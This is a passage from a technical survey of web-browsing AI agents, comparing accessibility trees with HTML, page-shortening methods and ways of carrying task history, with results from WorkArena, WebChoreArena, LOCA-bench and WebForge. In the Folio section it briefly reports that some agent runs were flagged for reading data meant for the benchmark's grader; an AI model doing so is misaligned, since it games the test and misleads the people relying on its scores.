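The test is also too small to support their conclusion, from the second row of the table, that pictures add little. Removing the image lowered the score by three pages, again too few to be significant, but the confidence interval includes a loss of up to 18 points. Plain screenshots scored only 2% because GPT-4o couldn't give accurate coordinates, a problem newer models have largely overcome.

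### When strong models read the whole page

In *Read More, Think More* (April 2026), Enomoto and colleagues questioned whether agents should get shortened pages. They ran a range of models on 330 WorkArena tasks, ten versions each of 33 types, once with the accessibility tree and once with HTML. With GPT-5.1, the tree averaged 6,720 tokens per step and the HTML 56,653. Their HTML also included layout information from the page's style rules, such as which elements lie on top of others.

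| Model | Tree | HTML | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 73.3% | +17.5 |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 49.1% | 57.9% | +8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | +14.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, up to 16,384 thinking tokens | 45.5% | 56.7% | +11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, up to 128 thinking tokens | 28.5% | 34.5% | +6.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 39.7% | 32.1% | −7.6 |
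| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 46.7% | 38.8% | −7.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 46.4% | 27.6% | −18.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 20.0% | 18.2% | −1.8 |

The small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b was less than ten points behind GPT-5.1 when given the tree, but 46 points behind when given HTML. A test that supplies only trees can therefore make the gap between a weak model and a strong one look much smaller than it is.

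Thinking tokens are the tokens a model generates to reason before it answers. Allowing more of them roughly doubled the benefit of HTML for GPT-5.1 and Gemini. For gpt-oss-20b, it raised the score by 26 points with the tree but only 9 with HTML, which widened the tree's lead over HTML.

Some of HTML's advantage came from its notation, which used tags where the tree used indentation. When Enomoto and colleagues wrote the tree with tags, GPT-5.1's score rose to 60.0%, which reduced HTML's advantage from 17.5 points to 13.3. When they wrote Gemini's HTML with indentation, HTML's advantage shrank from 11.2 points to 2.7, or about nine tasks. The content of the HTML clearly helped GPT-5.1, but most of Gemini's gain may have come from the tags.

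The effect also depended on task type. The next table converts the published percentages into the net number of tasks gained or lost when HTML replaced the tree, with GPT-5.1 and gpt-oss-20b both at high effort.

| Type of task | Tasks | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering a list | 60 | +29 | +39 | +3 |
| Sorting a list | 60 | +22 | 0 | −7 |
| Reading charts | 40 | +10 | +5 | +1 |
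| Filling in a form | 50 | −6 | +4 | −18 |
| Ordering from a catalogue | 90 | +2 | 0 | −37 |
| Searching help articles | 10 | +1 | 0 | −4 |
| Using menus | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the strong models' gains came from lists. To filter a list in ServiceNow, a user has to open a hidden menu and build conditions in an unusual control. In 2024, every model that Drouin and colleagues tested with the tree scored zero on these tasks. The tree probably describes this control badly, and the HTML contains what is missing. The tree was evidently good enough for catalogue orders, since GPT-5.1 gained almost nothing from the HTML there, but the extra text made gpt-oss-20b fail 37 more of the 90 order tasks.

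Enomoto and colleagues then counted the actions the browser rejected. Two kinds of error explain much of the pattern. The first is an action that names an identifier that isn't on the page. With HTML, these invented identifiers became much more common for gpt-oss-20b and for Gemini with little thinking, but hardly changed for GPT-5.1. A larger thinking budget also limited the increase for Gemini.

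The second error is a click on a covered element, such as a button behind a dialog. Every model made fewer of these errors when given HTML, and the drop was largest for the strong models. Enomoto and colleagues suggest that the models used a few layout numbers in the HTML to work out which element was on top. They did not test the HTML without those numbers, so this remains a plausible guess. If it is right, the numbers addressed the same problem that caused the consent-dialog failure on the flight-booking site.

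A screenshot is a cheaper addition. Adding one to the tree cost GPT-5.1 about 700 tokens per step and raised its score by 3.9 points at high effort and 6.7 at low effort. (The same study found that a record of earlier pages also helped most models.)

WorkArena is a single platform, and its unusual controls may make HTML more useful there than on a typical shopping site. Newer models have also surpassed the most recent ones in the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1. If the pattern continues, these newer models should benefit at least as much from long pages.

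### What a page can't lose

In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, the same team (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) studied how little of a page an agent needs. They took successful runs, deleted pieces of a page at one step, and checked whether the agent then failed. By deleting smaller and smaller groups, they looked for the smallest set of pieces whose loss caused failure. On the 59 WorkArena steps where they found one, the set averaged about two pieces, such as a button's text or a field's current value.

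This gives a quick way to compare reduction methods. A method's coverage is the share of test pages on which it keeps the whole critical set:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{pages with every critical piece kept}}{\text{all test pages}}$$

Coverage closely tracked success on real runs, and measuring it for all the methods took 48 minutes instead of 232 hours.

The critical pieces differed between sites. On WebLinx, a collection of recorded browsing on many websites, 60% of the critical sets included text. On WorkArena, only 31% did, while 17% included an `id` attribute and 10% a `class`. Accessibility trees leave out these attributes, which fits the finding that strong models did better on WorkArena with HTML. Because of these differences, a rule that is safe on one site may delete something essential on another.

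Enomoto and colleagues also timed each method. With unshortened HTML, an average step on WorkArena took 65.7 seconds. When FocusAgent used a very large model to select from the HTML, the selection alone took 106 seconds, so it made the agent slower. Keyword ranking took about a tenth of a second but often lost critical pieces of the HTML.

The best compromise was a pruning program that a language model wrote and repeatedly revised, using training examples from the same site. It kept about a fifth of the HTML and cut the time per step to 30.2 seconds, but the agent retained only 84% of its original success rate. That is a large loss to accept for a faster agent, and the program would need new examples for each new site.

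### Text that doesn't fit and text that distracts

A page that exceeds the context window has to be shortened, and almost any thought-out method works better than cutting off the end. Larger windows have made this problem rarer, but text that fits can still make the model reason worse.

Gaur and Lane argue that this second problem affects all models, regardless of capability or window size. They propose a separate model call to read the page and pass on only the relevant elements, but they have not tested it. GPT-5.1 did much better with eight times as much text, which counts against the strong form of their claim. But HTML contains more information as well as more clutter, so the comparison can't show that clutter is harmless. A better test would remove text without adding information.

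FocusAgent comes close to this. The open-weight model Qwen3-235B completed 27.0% of the WorkArena tasks when given whole trees, which fitted within its context limit, and 38.2% when GPT-5-mini removed 59% of each tree. GPT-5-mini arguably did part of the task by finding the relevant lines, but the rate still rose to 34.2% when a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, selected them. Distraction therefore seems to have been a problem for Qwen3-235B. The stronger GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained nothing from shorter trees on these tasks, nor did Qwen3-235B on WebArena.

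Kwon and Lee found a small benefit even for a strong model. Their system divides the accessibility tree into single-purpose regions, such as a search bar or a product grid, and a small model describes each in a line or two. When the agent reaches a new page, its main model reads these descriptions and picks the regions it needs. It then sees those regions in full and only the stated purpose of the others, but can ask for the whole page if something is missing. On WebArena, this shortened GPT-5.1's observations by 30%, to about 4,300 tokens, while success rose from 45.2% to 47.5%. A gain this small could be chance, and the descriptions may have helped more than the shortening did. Unlike FocusAgent, this method shows the agent what was left out, so a missing "Preview" button would be easier to look for.

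Shortening a page is thus most useful when the model is weak or has a small thinking budget, and safest when the removed text repeats something else on the page. It helps a strong model with a large thinking budget less, though it still saves time and money. At 2 dollars per million input tokens, the price Kerboua and colleagues give for GPT-4.1, reading WorkArena's HTML for 15 steps would cost about 1.70 dollars, compared with 20 cents for the tree. GPT-5.1 completed nearly three-quarters of the tasks with the longer pages, but just over half with the shorter ones.

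## Carrying the history of a task from page to page

Every page the harness keeps makes the context longer, but an agent that discards old pages loses the prices it saw, its half-finished counts and the record of which clicks didn't work. Most harnesses therefore keep only part of the history, and success on a long task depends partly on what they keep.

### How the tokens add up

Suppose each observation is $o$ tokens long and the harness keeps them all. At step $t$ the model reads $o \cdot t$ tokens, and over $T$ steps it reads

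$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} o\,t = o \cdot \frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the total. The table gives the total for WorkArena's usual limit of 15 steps, using page sizes rounded from Enomoto and colleagues' measurements.

| Tokens read | Accessibility tree, 6,700 per page | HTML, 56,700 per page |
|---|---|---|
| At step 15, with every page kept | 100,500 | 850,500 |
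| Over all 15 steps, with every page kept | 804,000 | 6,804,000 |
| Over all 15 steps, with only the current page | 100,500 | 850,500 |

Keeping every page therefore makes a run eight times as expensive. At $2 per million input tokens, such a run costs $1.61 with trees and $13.61 with HTML. The 18th page of HTML would overflow a million-token context window.

Caching makes this much cheaper. The model's provider stores its work on the part of the input that hasn't changed since the last step and charges less for reading that part again. *Folio* (Ruan, Peng et al., 2026) gives prices for DeepSeek-V4-Pro at which new input costs 30 times as much as cached input. If the cache never fails, each page costs the full price once and a thirtieth of it at every later step, so the bill for 15 steps falls by about 85%. But caching doesn't shorten the context. In the paper's tests, one agent got 94% of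 its input from the cache and still sent the model up to 900,000 tokens at a time. Caching also makes tidying the history costly, because changing an old page forces the provider to reprocess everything after it.

The usual compromise, described in *M²* (2026), is to keep the agent's reasoning and action from every step but only the last few pages. The context still grows, but by a short passage per step instead of a whole page. *OpenWebRL* (2026) tested both parts of this compromise by training versions of a small agent that works from screenshots. Without its past reasoning, the agent's success rate fell by 14.6 points on WebVoyager, 23.7 on Online-Mind2Web and 8.6 on DeepShop, a shopping benchmark. Keeping older screenshots changed the three scores by −1.9, +0.3 and −4.0 points. This agent evidently needed its past reasoning much more than the old pages, but that reasoning can only replace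 the pages if it includes the facts that later steps depend on.

### Chores that need a good memory

*WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains 532 tasks that test whether agents remember such facts. The tasks use WebArena's four main sites. Some require the agent to collect many items from a page, such as every review score in a product category. Others require a calculation, such as the total number of comments on a forum's 40 most discussed posts. Others require the agent to find information on one page, such as pricing rules, and apply it on another.

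The agents had 50 steps per task. These are the success rates with BrowserGym, a widely used harness, leaving out WebArena's map tasks:

| Model | WebArena | WebChoreArena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.4% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.2% | 44.9% |

GPT-4o completed very few of these chores but over a third of the ordinary tasks on the same sites. The gap was much smaller for Gemini, the strongest of the three models, all of which are now old.

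Gemini's results also depended on the harness. Tasks that involve collecting many items at once were its best category with BrowserGym and its worst with another harness, AgentOccam. Miyai and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two harnesses manage memory.

Gemini could count items accurately on one page but made mistakes when a count spanned several. In one run, it reached the second page of a list, treated it as the first and navigated away. In another, it had to restart a count of a user's forum posts and couldn't reconcile the new numbers with the earlier ones. It also forgot conditions in the instructions, such as choosing only products with more than five reviews.

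Some failures had little to do with memory. Gemini made noticeably more arithmetic mistakes when it had to add or multiply more than 15 numbers. Giving it a calculator raised its score on 215 calculation tasks only from 40.0% to 42.8%, mainly because it used the calculator on just 41 of them.

### Returning to an earlier errand

Each WebChoreArena task starts afresh, as most benchmark tasks do. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* notes that tasks in WebArena and WorkArena are largely self-contained, so an agent seldom needs information from many tasks earlier. But a real user might ask an assistant to save a film and say days later, "Buy that film we saved."

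Chung, Zhang and colleagues tested requests like this in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025). They took 56 tasks that a Claude agent had already completed on live websites and had a language model split each one in two. Each second half leaves out a detail that the agent can find only in the first. For example, after finding hotels near an airport, the agent might have to find restaurants near "that airport".

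The researchers inserted records of unrelated tasks between the halves until the context reached a chosen length, from 25,000 to 150,000 tokens. For each step, these records contained the agent's thought, action and reflection and the page's web address, but not the page itself. The harness then moved the browser to the last address in the inserted records and gave the agent the second half of the task. To succeed, the agent had to pass all of the task's fixed checkpoints, which averaged 4.5 per task.

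With nothing inserted, GPT-4.1 completed 44.4% of the tasks and o4-mini completed 46.2%. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 completed only 2.7%, while o4-mini, the one reasoning model in the test, completed 21.2%. The next table shows how runs ended, averaged over the context lengths. (Llama 4's tests went no further than 75,000 tokens.)

| How the run ended | Claude 3.7 | GPT-4.1 | Llama 4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
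| Success | 30.8% | 14.4% | 27.0% | 33.9% |
| Out of steps, repeating the same actions | 16.7% | 44.3% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Out of steps, without a loop | 35.0% | 32.7% | 40.0% | 19.4% |
| Stopped before finishing | 16.4% | 6.9% | 11.6% | 2.7% |
| Technical and other errors | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The prompt included instructions for breaking out of a loop, but most of the agents kept repeating a useless action. Agents that ran out of steps without looping were often exploring the wrong part of a site, or the wrong site. One agent stopped early on a task to find cruises from Miami to the Bahamas. It remembered the cruise company's website but not the route, so it ran a general search and ended the task there.

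After the insertions, GPT-4.1 got back to the right website in only 28% of runs. Agents usually carried on with the last inserted task. One agent that should have been looking for a map of a theme park in Mexico kept searching for restaurants on Yelp.

This suggests that length was not the only cause. With nothing inserted, the agent presumably started the second half on the page where it had ended the first. In every other condition, it started on an irrelevant site, with an irrelevant task most recent in its history. Chung and colleagues describe a sharp drop as soon as they inserted anything, which the irrelevant site and task could explain as well as context length could. A model's further decline between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens would better measure the effect of length alone.

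As a remedy, they added a separate model call before each action to summarise the parts of the history relevant to the current task, and the harness appended the summary to the context. At 150,000 tokens, this modestly raised the success rates of Claude, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. The full history remained in the context, and in a few cases the agent received a correct summary but still continued with the inserted task.

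### LOCA-bench

The models in that experiment are more than a year old. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested newer ones, though without a browser. Its agents call tools connected to simulated services such as email, a calendar, an online shop and a course-management system. It has 15 kinds of task, each in five versions, and the researchers can add data to the services without changing the instructions. They measure the size of an environment by the number of tokens in all the tool outputs an agent would need to read.

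| Model | Context window | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 130,000 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Some of the drop occurred because the harness cut off the oldest text once the window was full. This truncation can't explain Gemini's results, because its average run in the 128,000-token environments was 101,000 tokens, about a tenth of its window and less than the material it was supposed to read.

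Agents generally stopped looking too early. The environments kept growing beyond 96,000 tokens, but most models made no more tool calls than before. One agent had to find all the products in a shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found no matches and gave up, although the shop had more than 200. Agents also misreported facts they had already found. One read a machine's vibration level correctly as 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46.

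Larger environments also mean more work, since 200 products take longer to check than 20. The table therefore doesn't separate the effect of a long context from that of a longer task.

### Reading the page less often

With larger windows, summaries and memory systems, the agent still reads the page after every action. Gaur and Lane argue that this repeated reading is the real problem. Filling in an email address requires knowing only that the field is there and empty, yet the agent may first read tens of thousands of tokens, even if the page has not changed. They blame the surplus text for worse reasoning, repeated actions and loss of the original goal.

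In their design, the main model sees only the elements that a separate page-reading call passes on. It plans several actions at once, and a program carries them out. After each action, the program checks for four triggers, which requires no model call:

- The browser has moved to a new address.
- A new interactive element, such as a menu or dialog, has appeared.
- The action has failed or timed out, or its target is no longer available.
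- The page has changed for a reason unrelated to the action, such as a timed cookie banner.

If any of these happens, the agent reads the page again and makes a new plan. Otherwise the program goes on to the next action. In Gaur and Lane's invented example of buying headphones, the agent needs to read the page only six times to take 12 actions.

They ran no experiments, and they admit that the triggers would miss some important changes. A price might change without a new element appearing. An agent that selects "Software" instead of "Hardware" causes no error, so nothing prompts it to look again. The same could happen when our agent ticks the "Aria" filter by mistake. If the shop updates its list without changing the address, the program could keep following a plan made for the old list.

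The argument also conflates reading the whole page at each step with keeping every page afterwards, which a designer can separate. The ordinary agent in their example goes wrong after four full pages have accumulated in its context. A harness that discards old pages would prevent that accumulation, even if the agent still read each new page in full.

Gaur and Lane argue that the context window isn't the problem, citing AgentFold, a web agent that hit a limit of 100 turns on about a fifth of long tasks while its context held only about 7,000 tokens. Those runs didn't fail because the agent ran out of context. But 7,000 tokens is about the size of one accessibility tree, so the runs are also poor evidence that too much page text was the cause. A proper test would run the same agent on the same tasks under two conditions, one where it reads the page after every action and one where it reads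 the page only after a trigger.

### Keeping only what changed

Enomoto and colleagues tested a simpler way to save tokens. Along with the current accessibility tree, their agents received either no earlier pages, the last four, or the last nine. In another version, the harness replaced each of the nine earlier pages with a list of what had changed since the page before it. They ran these tests on the 330 WorkArena tasks from their comparison of trees with HTML.

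| Model | No earlier pages | Last 4 | Last 9 in full | Last 9 as changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 55.8% | 58.8% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 49.1% | 53.0% | 50.9% | 53.3% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 39.7% | 43.0% | 43.3% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large thinking budget | 45.5% | 48.2% | 50.0% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, small thinking budget | 28.5% | 39.4% | 39.4% | 33.3% |
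| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 46.7% | 49.1% | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 46.4% | 46.7% | 48.8% | 49.1% |
| *Average input tokens, GPT-5.1* | *6,720* | *26,184* | *39,011* | *13,670* |

Seeing earlier pages helped nearly every model, though a gain of 3 points is only ten tasks. Agents with more history were less likely to repeat their last action, especially when they had a small thinking budget. For most models, a list of changes worked about as well as the full pages and used roughly a third of the tokens. The exception was Gemini with a small thinking budget, which gained 10.9 points from the full pages but only 4.8 from the list of changes.

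A list of changes leaves out whatever stayed the same, so the agent may be unable to reconstruct an old page from it. It also does little to shorten the history when the agent moves to a completely different page, because nearly everything has changed. WorkArena's runs are short, and its forms and lists suit this method well, but an errand across ten shops would suit it less.

These results also suggest that old page text isn't always harmful. But nine trees are a small amount of text for a modern model, and the experiment didn't test histories containing nine pages of HTML.

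### Summaries and folded subtasks

When the context passes a set length, many harnesses have the model write a summary and delete the history it covers. Like a shortened page, a summary can leave out something the agent later needs. Suppose our agent summarises its search as "Tempo is the cheapest pair under 50 dollars". If the checkout then adds nine dollars for delivery, the agent may need the second-cheapest pair with free delivery, which isn't in the summary.

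In Zeng and colleagues' 128,000-token environments, summaries made almost no difference. GPT-5.2 completed two fewer of the 75 tasks with them, while Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 each completed two more. Compression may help more as the context grows. *Beyond Memory* (2026) compared several methods on LOCA-bench and found that success declined more slowly with ACON, a compression method, than with the full history. The paper's own agent keeps a record of the environment's current state and the requirements still to be met, and updates it after each observation. Its success rate stayed roughly level from 96,000 to 256,000 tokens, where it was 10.7 to 16.0 points ahead of the best alternative.

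Carelessly shortening a task's history can make agents less successful. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine older models artificial tasks, such as tracking account balances through a series of transactions. As the number of steps grew, success fell faster when the models received a shortened history. Each doubling of the number of steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69, compared with 0.44 for the full history. Mittal concludes that agents deteriorate because of the number of steps rather than the length of the context. A more cautious reading is that the shortened history left out some of the models' own earlier work that they needed. *AgentLongBench* (2026) also found that context length alone didn't explain failures in long episodes, and that retrieval and memory tools didn't reliably help.

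Folding is a more selective kind of summary. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a method called Context-Folding, in which the agent opens a separate branch for a subtask and reduces the branch to a short summary when the subtask is finished. For example, an agent might compare delivery charges at five shops and keep only the cheapest shop in its summary. The other pages no longer take up space in the context, but if that shop is out of stock, the agent has to repeat the comparison. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash completed 34.7% of a set of LOCA-bench tasks with this method.

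Ruan and colleagues designed Folio, a system for folding the history in a way that the agent can undo. Folio saves every tool result in full outside the context and gives it a short label. When the history grows too large to carry in full, a program replaces older turns with brief notes and a list of labelled actions. If the agent needs a missing detail, it can use the label to search the original result or run a small program on it.

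DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 75 LOCA-bench tasks in sessions of 15, so that the history of earlier tasks built up. It completed 66 with Folio and 54 with ordinary summaries in the same harness. A fold took 0.6 seconds, compared with 101 seconds for a summary, and the whole Folio run cost less than half as much. However, the version with summaries summarized only when its window was 90% full, at about 908,000 tokens, whereas Folio typically folded at 242,000. Some of the 12 extra tasks may therefore be due to a shorter context rather than the ability to recover old results. The totals also include 8 Folio runs and 11 summary runs that the benchmark's checks flagged for reading data meant for the grader.

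### Notes and programs

An agent can also write notes as it goes and discard the pages. *AMBER* (Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this on a smaller version of WebArena. Some agents rewrote a single note at every step, while others added a new note each time and could not change the old ones. The agents that only added notes had a success rate 4.09 points higher.

An agent that keeps its history in a single note has to copy each fact correctly every time it rewrites the note. The trained agents often dropped facts they needed later and warnings that an action had failed, and then repeated their mistakes. With more expensive training examples, these agents did equally well, so the method is harder to learn but not necessarily worse.

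With permanent notes, the agent loses anything it didn't write down once the page is gone, and an outdated price stays in the notes beside the new one. In AMBER, the agent also writes each note after choosing an action but before seeing the result, so it might record that it has put the headphones in the cart when a consent dialog has blocked the click. It can correct this error only by adding another note.

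A different approach keeps most of the data out of the context from the start. Lin, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Context as an Environment*, compared four agents on LOCA-bench, all running Qwen3.8-Max:

| How the agent handles its history | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises it | 86.7% | 65.3% |
| Moves old parts to a store that it can search | 88.0% | 66.7% |
| Calls tools from programs and keeps the results as variables | 89.3% | 85.3% |
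| The same, with a searchable log of the whole session | 89.3% | 86.7% |

Even the agent with summaries did far better than the models that Zeng and colleagues tested six months earlier. But it lost 21 points when the environment doubled in size, and the agent with a searchable store did no better, perhaps because an agent must know that something is missing before it can search for it. The agents that wrote programs had the same tasks and the same amount of data to process but lost only 3 to 4 points, so most of the decline in the other two probably came from having to pass that data through the context.

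The session log raised the number of completed tasks here by only one, out of 75. It mattered much more on BEAM, a test with questions about conversations of up to ten million tokens. When Lin and colleagues replaced the original conversations with summaries, their system's score fell from 73.1 to 19.9, most sharply on questions about exact values.

Programs also require a model that writes them well. With the same system at 256,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 58.7% of the LOCA-bench tasks and the small open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed 22.7%. Browser agents may gain less from this approach. LOCA-bench's tools return orderly records that a program can filter and count, but a fact on a web page may be inside a closed menu or a photograph, and the agent has to find it before a program can store it.

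## How the three difficulties act on one another

Web agents usually face more than one of these difficulties at once, because a long task usually involves some images and fills the context as it proceeds. It is therefore natural to describe the difficulties as compounding, but the word can mean several things, and the evidence is better for some of these meanings than for others.

### What compounding could mean

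Suppose an agent with screenshots completes 80% of a set of short tasks. Without screenshots it completes 60% of them, and on longer tasks, with screenshots, it completes 40%. Its score on long tasks without screenshots could follow one of three patterns:

- The losses add. The agent loses 20 points for the missing screenshots and 40 for the length, which leaves 20%.
- The losses multiply. It keeps three-quarters of its successes and then half of those, which leaves 30%.
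- One difficulty makes the other worse than multiplication predicts, so the agent completes fewer than 30%.

Multiplying sounds worse than adding but is milder, because the second loss applies only to what the first one left. A single ratio shows how a result compares with multiplication:

$$I = \frac{S_0 \, S_{AB}}{S_A \, S_B}$$

Here $S_0$ is the success rate with neither difficulty, $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the rates with one of them, and $S_{AB}$ is the rate with both. If the losses multiply, $I$ is 1. A value below 1 means the difficulties make each other worse, and a value above 1 means they partly overlap. In the example, $I$ is 0.67 if the losses add.

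### Three chances to fail at every step

At each step the agent has to read the page, decide what to do and hit the right element. Suppose it does each of these correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole step right is

$$0.99 \times 0.99 \times 0.99 \approx 0.970$$

and, if every error is fatal, its chance of completing 20 steps is

$$0.970^{20} \approx 0.55$$

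If only one of the three difficulties could cause a failure, the agent would complete 82% of the same tasks. Over 50 steps, it would complete 22% of tasks if all three could cause a failure and 61% if only one could.

In this model, no difficulty affects another. Success drops from 82% with one difficulty to 55% with all three because the three success rates multiply (0.82 cubed is 0.55). A low score on tasks that combine all three is therefore no evidence that the difficulties make one another worse.

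Task length complicates the test further because losses compound over steps. If removing screenshots lowers the chance of reading a page correctly from 99% to 97%, the agent keeps 98% of its successes on one-step tasks but only 66% on 20-step tasks. $I$ falls well below 1, even though the missing screenshots do the same harm at every step. When one of the two difficulties is length, we therefore have to check whether the loss per step also grows with task length.

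Real errors aren't independent either. An agent that misreads a page will usually choose the wrong action too, and two errors in one step do no more damage than one. Whole tasks can then go better than the separate error rates suggest. Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, built 65 imitation websites and graded each skill, such as filtering a list, within 369 tasks. Qwen3.5-9B passed between 55% and 71% of the skill checks in six of the seven skill families, and 24% in the seventh, dragging. It still completed 54.7% of the tasks, each of which requires every necessary skill. Two independent skills at 60% would both succeed only 36% of the time, so the failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks. (Long tasks also contribute more skill checks, which lowers those rates somewhat.)

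Getting better at single interactions doesn't automatically make an agent better at full tasks. Pham-Dinh and colleagues trained a smaller model on single interactions, and its success on them rose by 24.9 points on websites it had not seen. The gain didn't carry over directly to full tasks, so they had to add a planner that split each task into short pieces like the ones in training. Success on full tasks at unseen sites then rose by 19.4 points.

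An early error can also make later ones likelier. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for this. Let $\bar{q}$ be the chance of an error at a step when everything before it was correct, and let $c$ measure how much earlier errors add to the risk. The chance of an error at step $t$ is then about

$$q_t \approx \bar{q}\,(1 + c)^{t-1}$$

With $\bar{q} = 0.03$ and $c = 0.05$, a 20-step run contains about 1.0 errors on average instead of 0.6, and a 50-step run contains 6.3 instead of 1.5. These values are illustrative, since the paper doesn't estimate $c$.

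### How one difficulty leads to another

Suppose our user wants red headphones, and the agent mistakes the Tempo pair for red because the photograph has a red background. It notes "Tempo, red, 42.50 dollars". A few steps later the harness drops the screenshot, and only the note remains. The agent can then buy the wrong pair even if every later decision is sensible.

*MemDoctor* (2026) tracked errors like this through a model's memory of long conversations that included images. Inserting a wrong value raised the failure rate by 43 points, and 97% of the wrong answers quoted the false record. The rate rose by 68 points when no other evidence was available, but by only 10 when other records or saved images still supported the right answer. An agent that misreads an image is therefore more likely to answer correctly later if it keeps the image, but keeping images uses more tokens.

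Fuller pages also leave less room in the context window for the history of earlier steps. The HTML that helped strong models on WorkArena would fill a 200,000-token window after three pages. *Web$hell* (2026) describes a similar trade-off between cleaned-up text and full browser pages. Cleaned-up text suits an agent that gathers facts from many pages, but it can lose the structure needed to operate buttons and fields. A full browser page keeps that structure but takes up much more of the context.

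An agent often can't recover lost information from the current page. *From Interaction to Capability* (2026) asked a model the same questions at the same points in phone tasks, varying only the history it received. The model got 73% of the answers wrong with the current screen and recent actions, compared with 12% with up to seven earlier screenshots and 8% with the full history.

Agents may also fail to notice that information is missing. One artificial test in *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) required an agent to combine two earlier results, one of which had left its context. The agent answered 3,090 instead of 6,392 and didn't mention that anything was missing. An agent that keeps a wrong answer like this one may calculate its later steps correctly, but from the wrong number.

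Shortening the page can hide a change that the agent needs to see, such as the "Aria" box that our agent ticked by mistake. If the harness drops the checkbox as irrelevant to the request, the agent reads and clicks as well as before but loses its best chance of noticing the mistake. In the recovery formula from earlier, an agent that gets 97% of steps right completes 79% of 20-step tasks if it repairs 60% of its errors, but only 65% if it repairs 30%.

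Perception errors can also make a task longer. *WebRetriever* (2026) describes an agent that had to find how many points Stephen Curry scored in the latest game. The number was already on the page, but the agent decided it had to click on it.

*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a more serious case in a screenshot agent that later came second in the WebRetriever Challenge. The model received a shrunken copy of each screenshot, but the harness treated the model's coordinates as positions on the full-size page, so every click landed at three-quarters of the intended distance from the top and left edges. The agent kept trying and hit the step limit on 67% of 24 test tasks. A version with corrected scaling hit the limit on only 4% of them and completed 20 tasks instead of 8. That version included other changes, but Han attributes most of the gain to the corrected clicks. From the scores alone, the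 grounding fault would have looked like an inability to handle long tasks.

Each extra step adds text, which can make the agent lose its place. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models process a series of items while keeping a written count. Inserting extra text harmed the count far more than it harmed the processing of each item. On the web, an agent that loses count has to start again or guess. Gaur and Lane cite an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway through nearly half of its runs on a smaller version of WebArena.

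The history can also carry a mistake forward. Han's agent sometimes ended a reply with a stray end-of-turn marker, which the harness typed into search boxes. Each reply went back into the history, so the marker kept reappearing. In one run the agent worked out what was wrong but still repeated the marker until it ran out of steps. Of the 13 affected runs that Han could score, one succeeded, compared with 41.7% of the unaffected runs.

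Past errors affect some models more than others. Sinha and colleagues also separated the effect of length from self-conditioning, the tendency of past errors to cause new ones. The largest models were still almost perfect after 100 turns when their history contained no errors, so length alone hardly hurt them. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning can evidently stop a model from imitating its own mistakes, but it can't recover information that the harness has discarded, such as the colour of the headphones in a photograph.

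### WebForge

The most direct evidence on web tasks comes from WebForge, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in April 2026. Language-model agents planned and built its websites, added nuisances such as pop-ups and delays, and replayed each solution in a browser. Of 1,260 candidate tasks, 934 passed. Each is rated from 1 to 3 on seven dimensions of difficulty: the number of page changes, the number of options on a page, the amount of interaction on each page, visual complexity, information density, reasoning, and the risk of irreversible actions.

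One hard task is to book a wedding venue. The agent has to find the cheaper dates on a colour-coded calendar, check a chart on another page for when the white roses are in full bloom, and choose a Saturday that meets both conditions. It then books for 80 guests and reports the confirmation code and total cost. If the agent misreads the calendar or the chart, it may pick the wrong date and still complete all the later steps correctly.

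The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's success rate with and without screenshots, and the share of its original score that it kept. The model had the DOM in both cases.

| Tasks sorted by | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall difficulty | 86.4% → 80.1% (93%) | 82.1% → 61.8% (75%) | 58.0% → 34.8% (60%) |
| Visual complexity | 90.8% → 87.4% (96%) | 78.9% → 56.7% (72%) | 55.8% → 28.9% (52%) |
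| Number of page changes | 86.5% → 79.5% (92%) | 78.9% → 59.7% (76%) | 60.2% → 36.5% (61%) |
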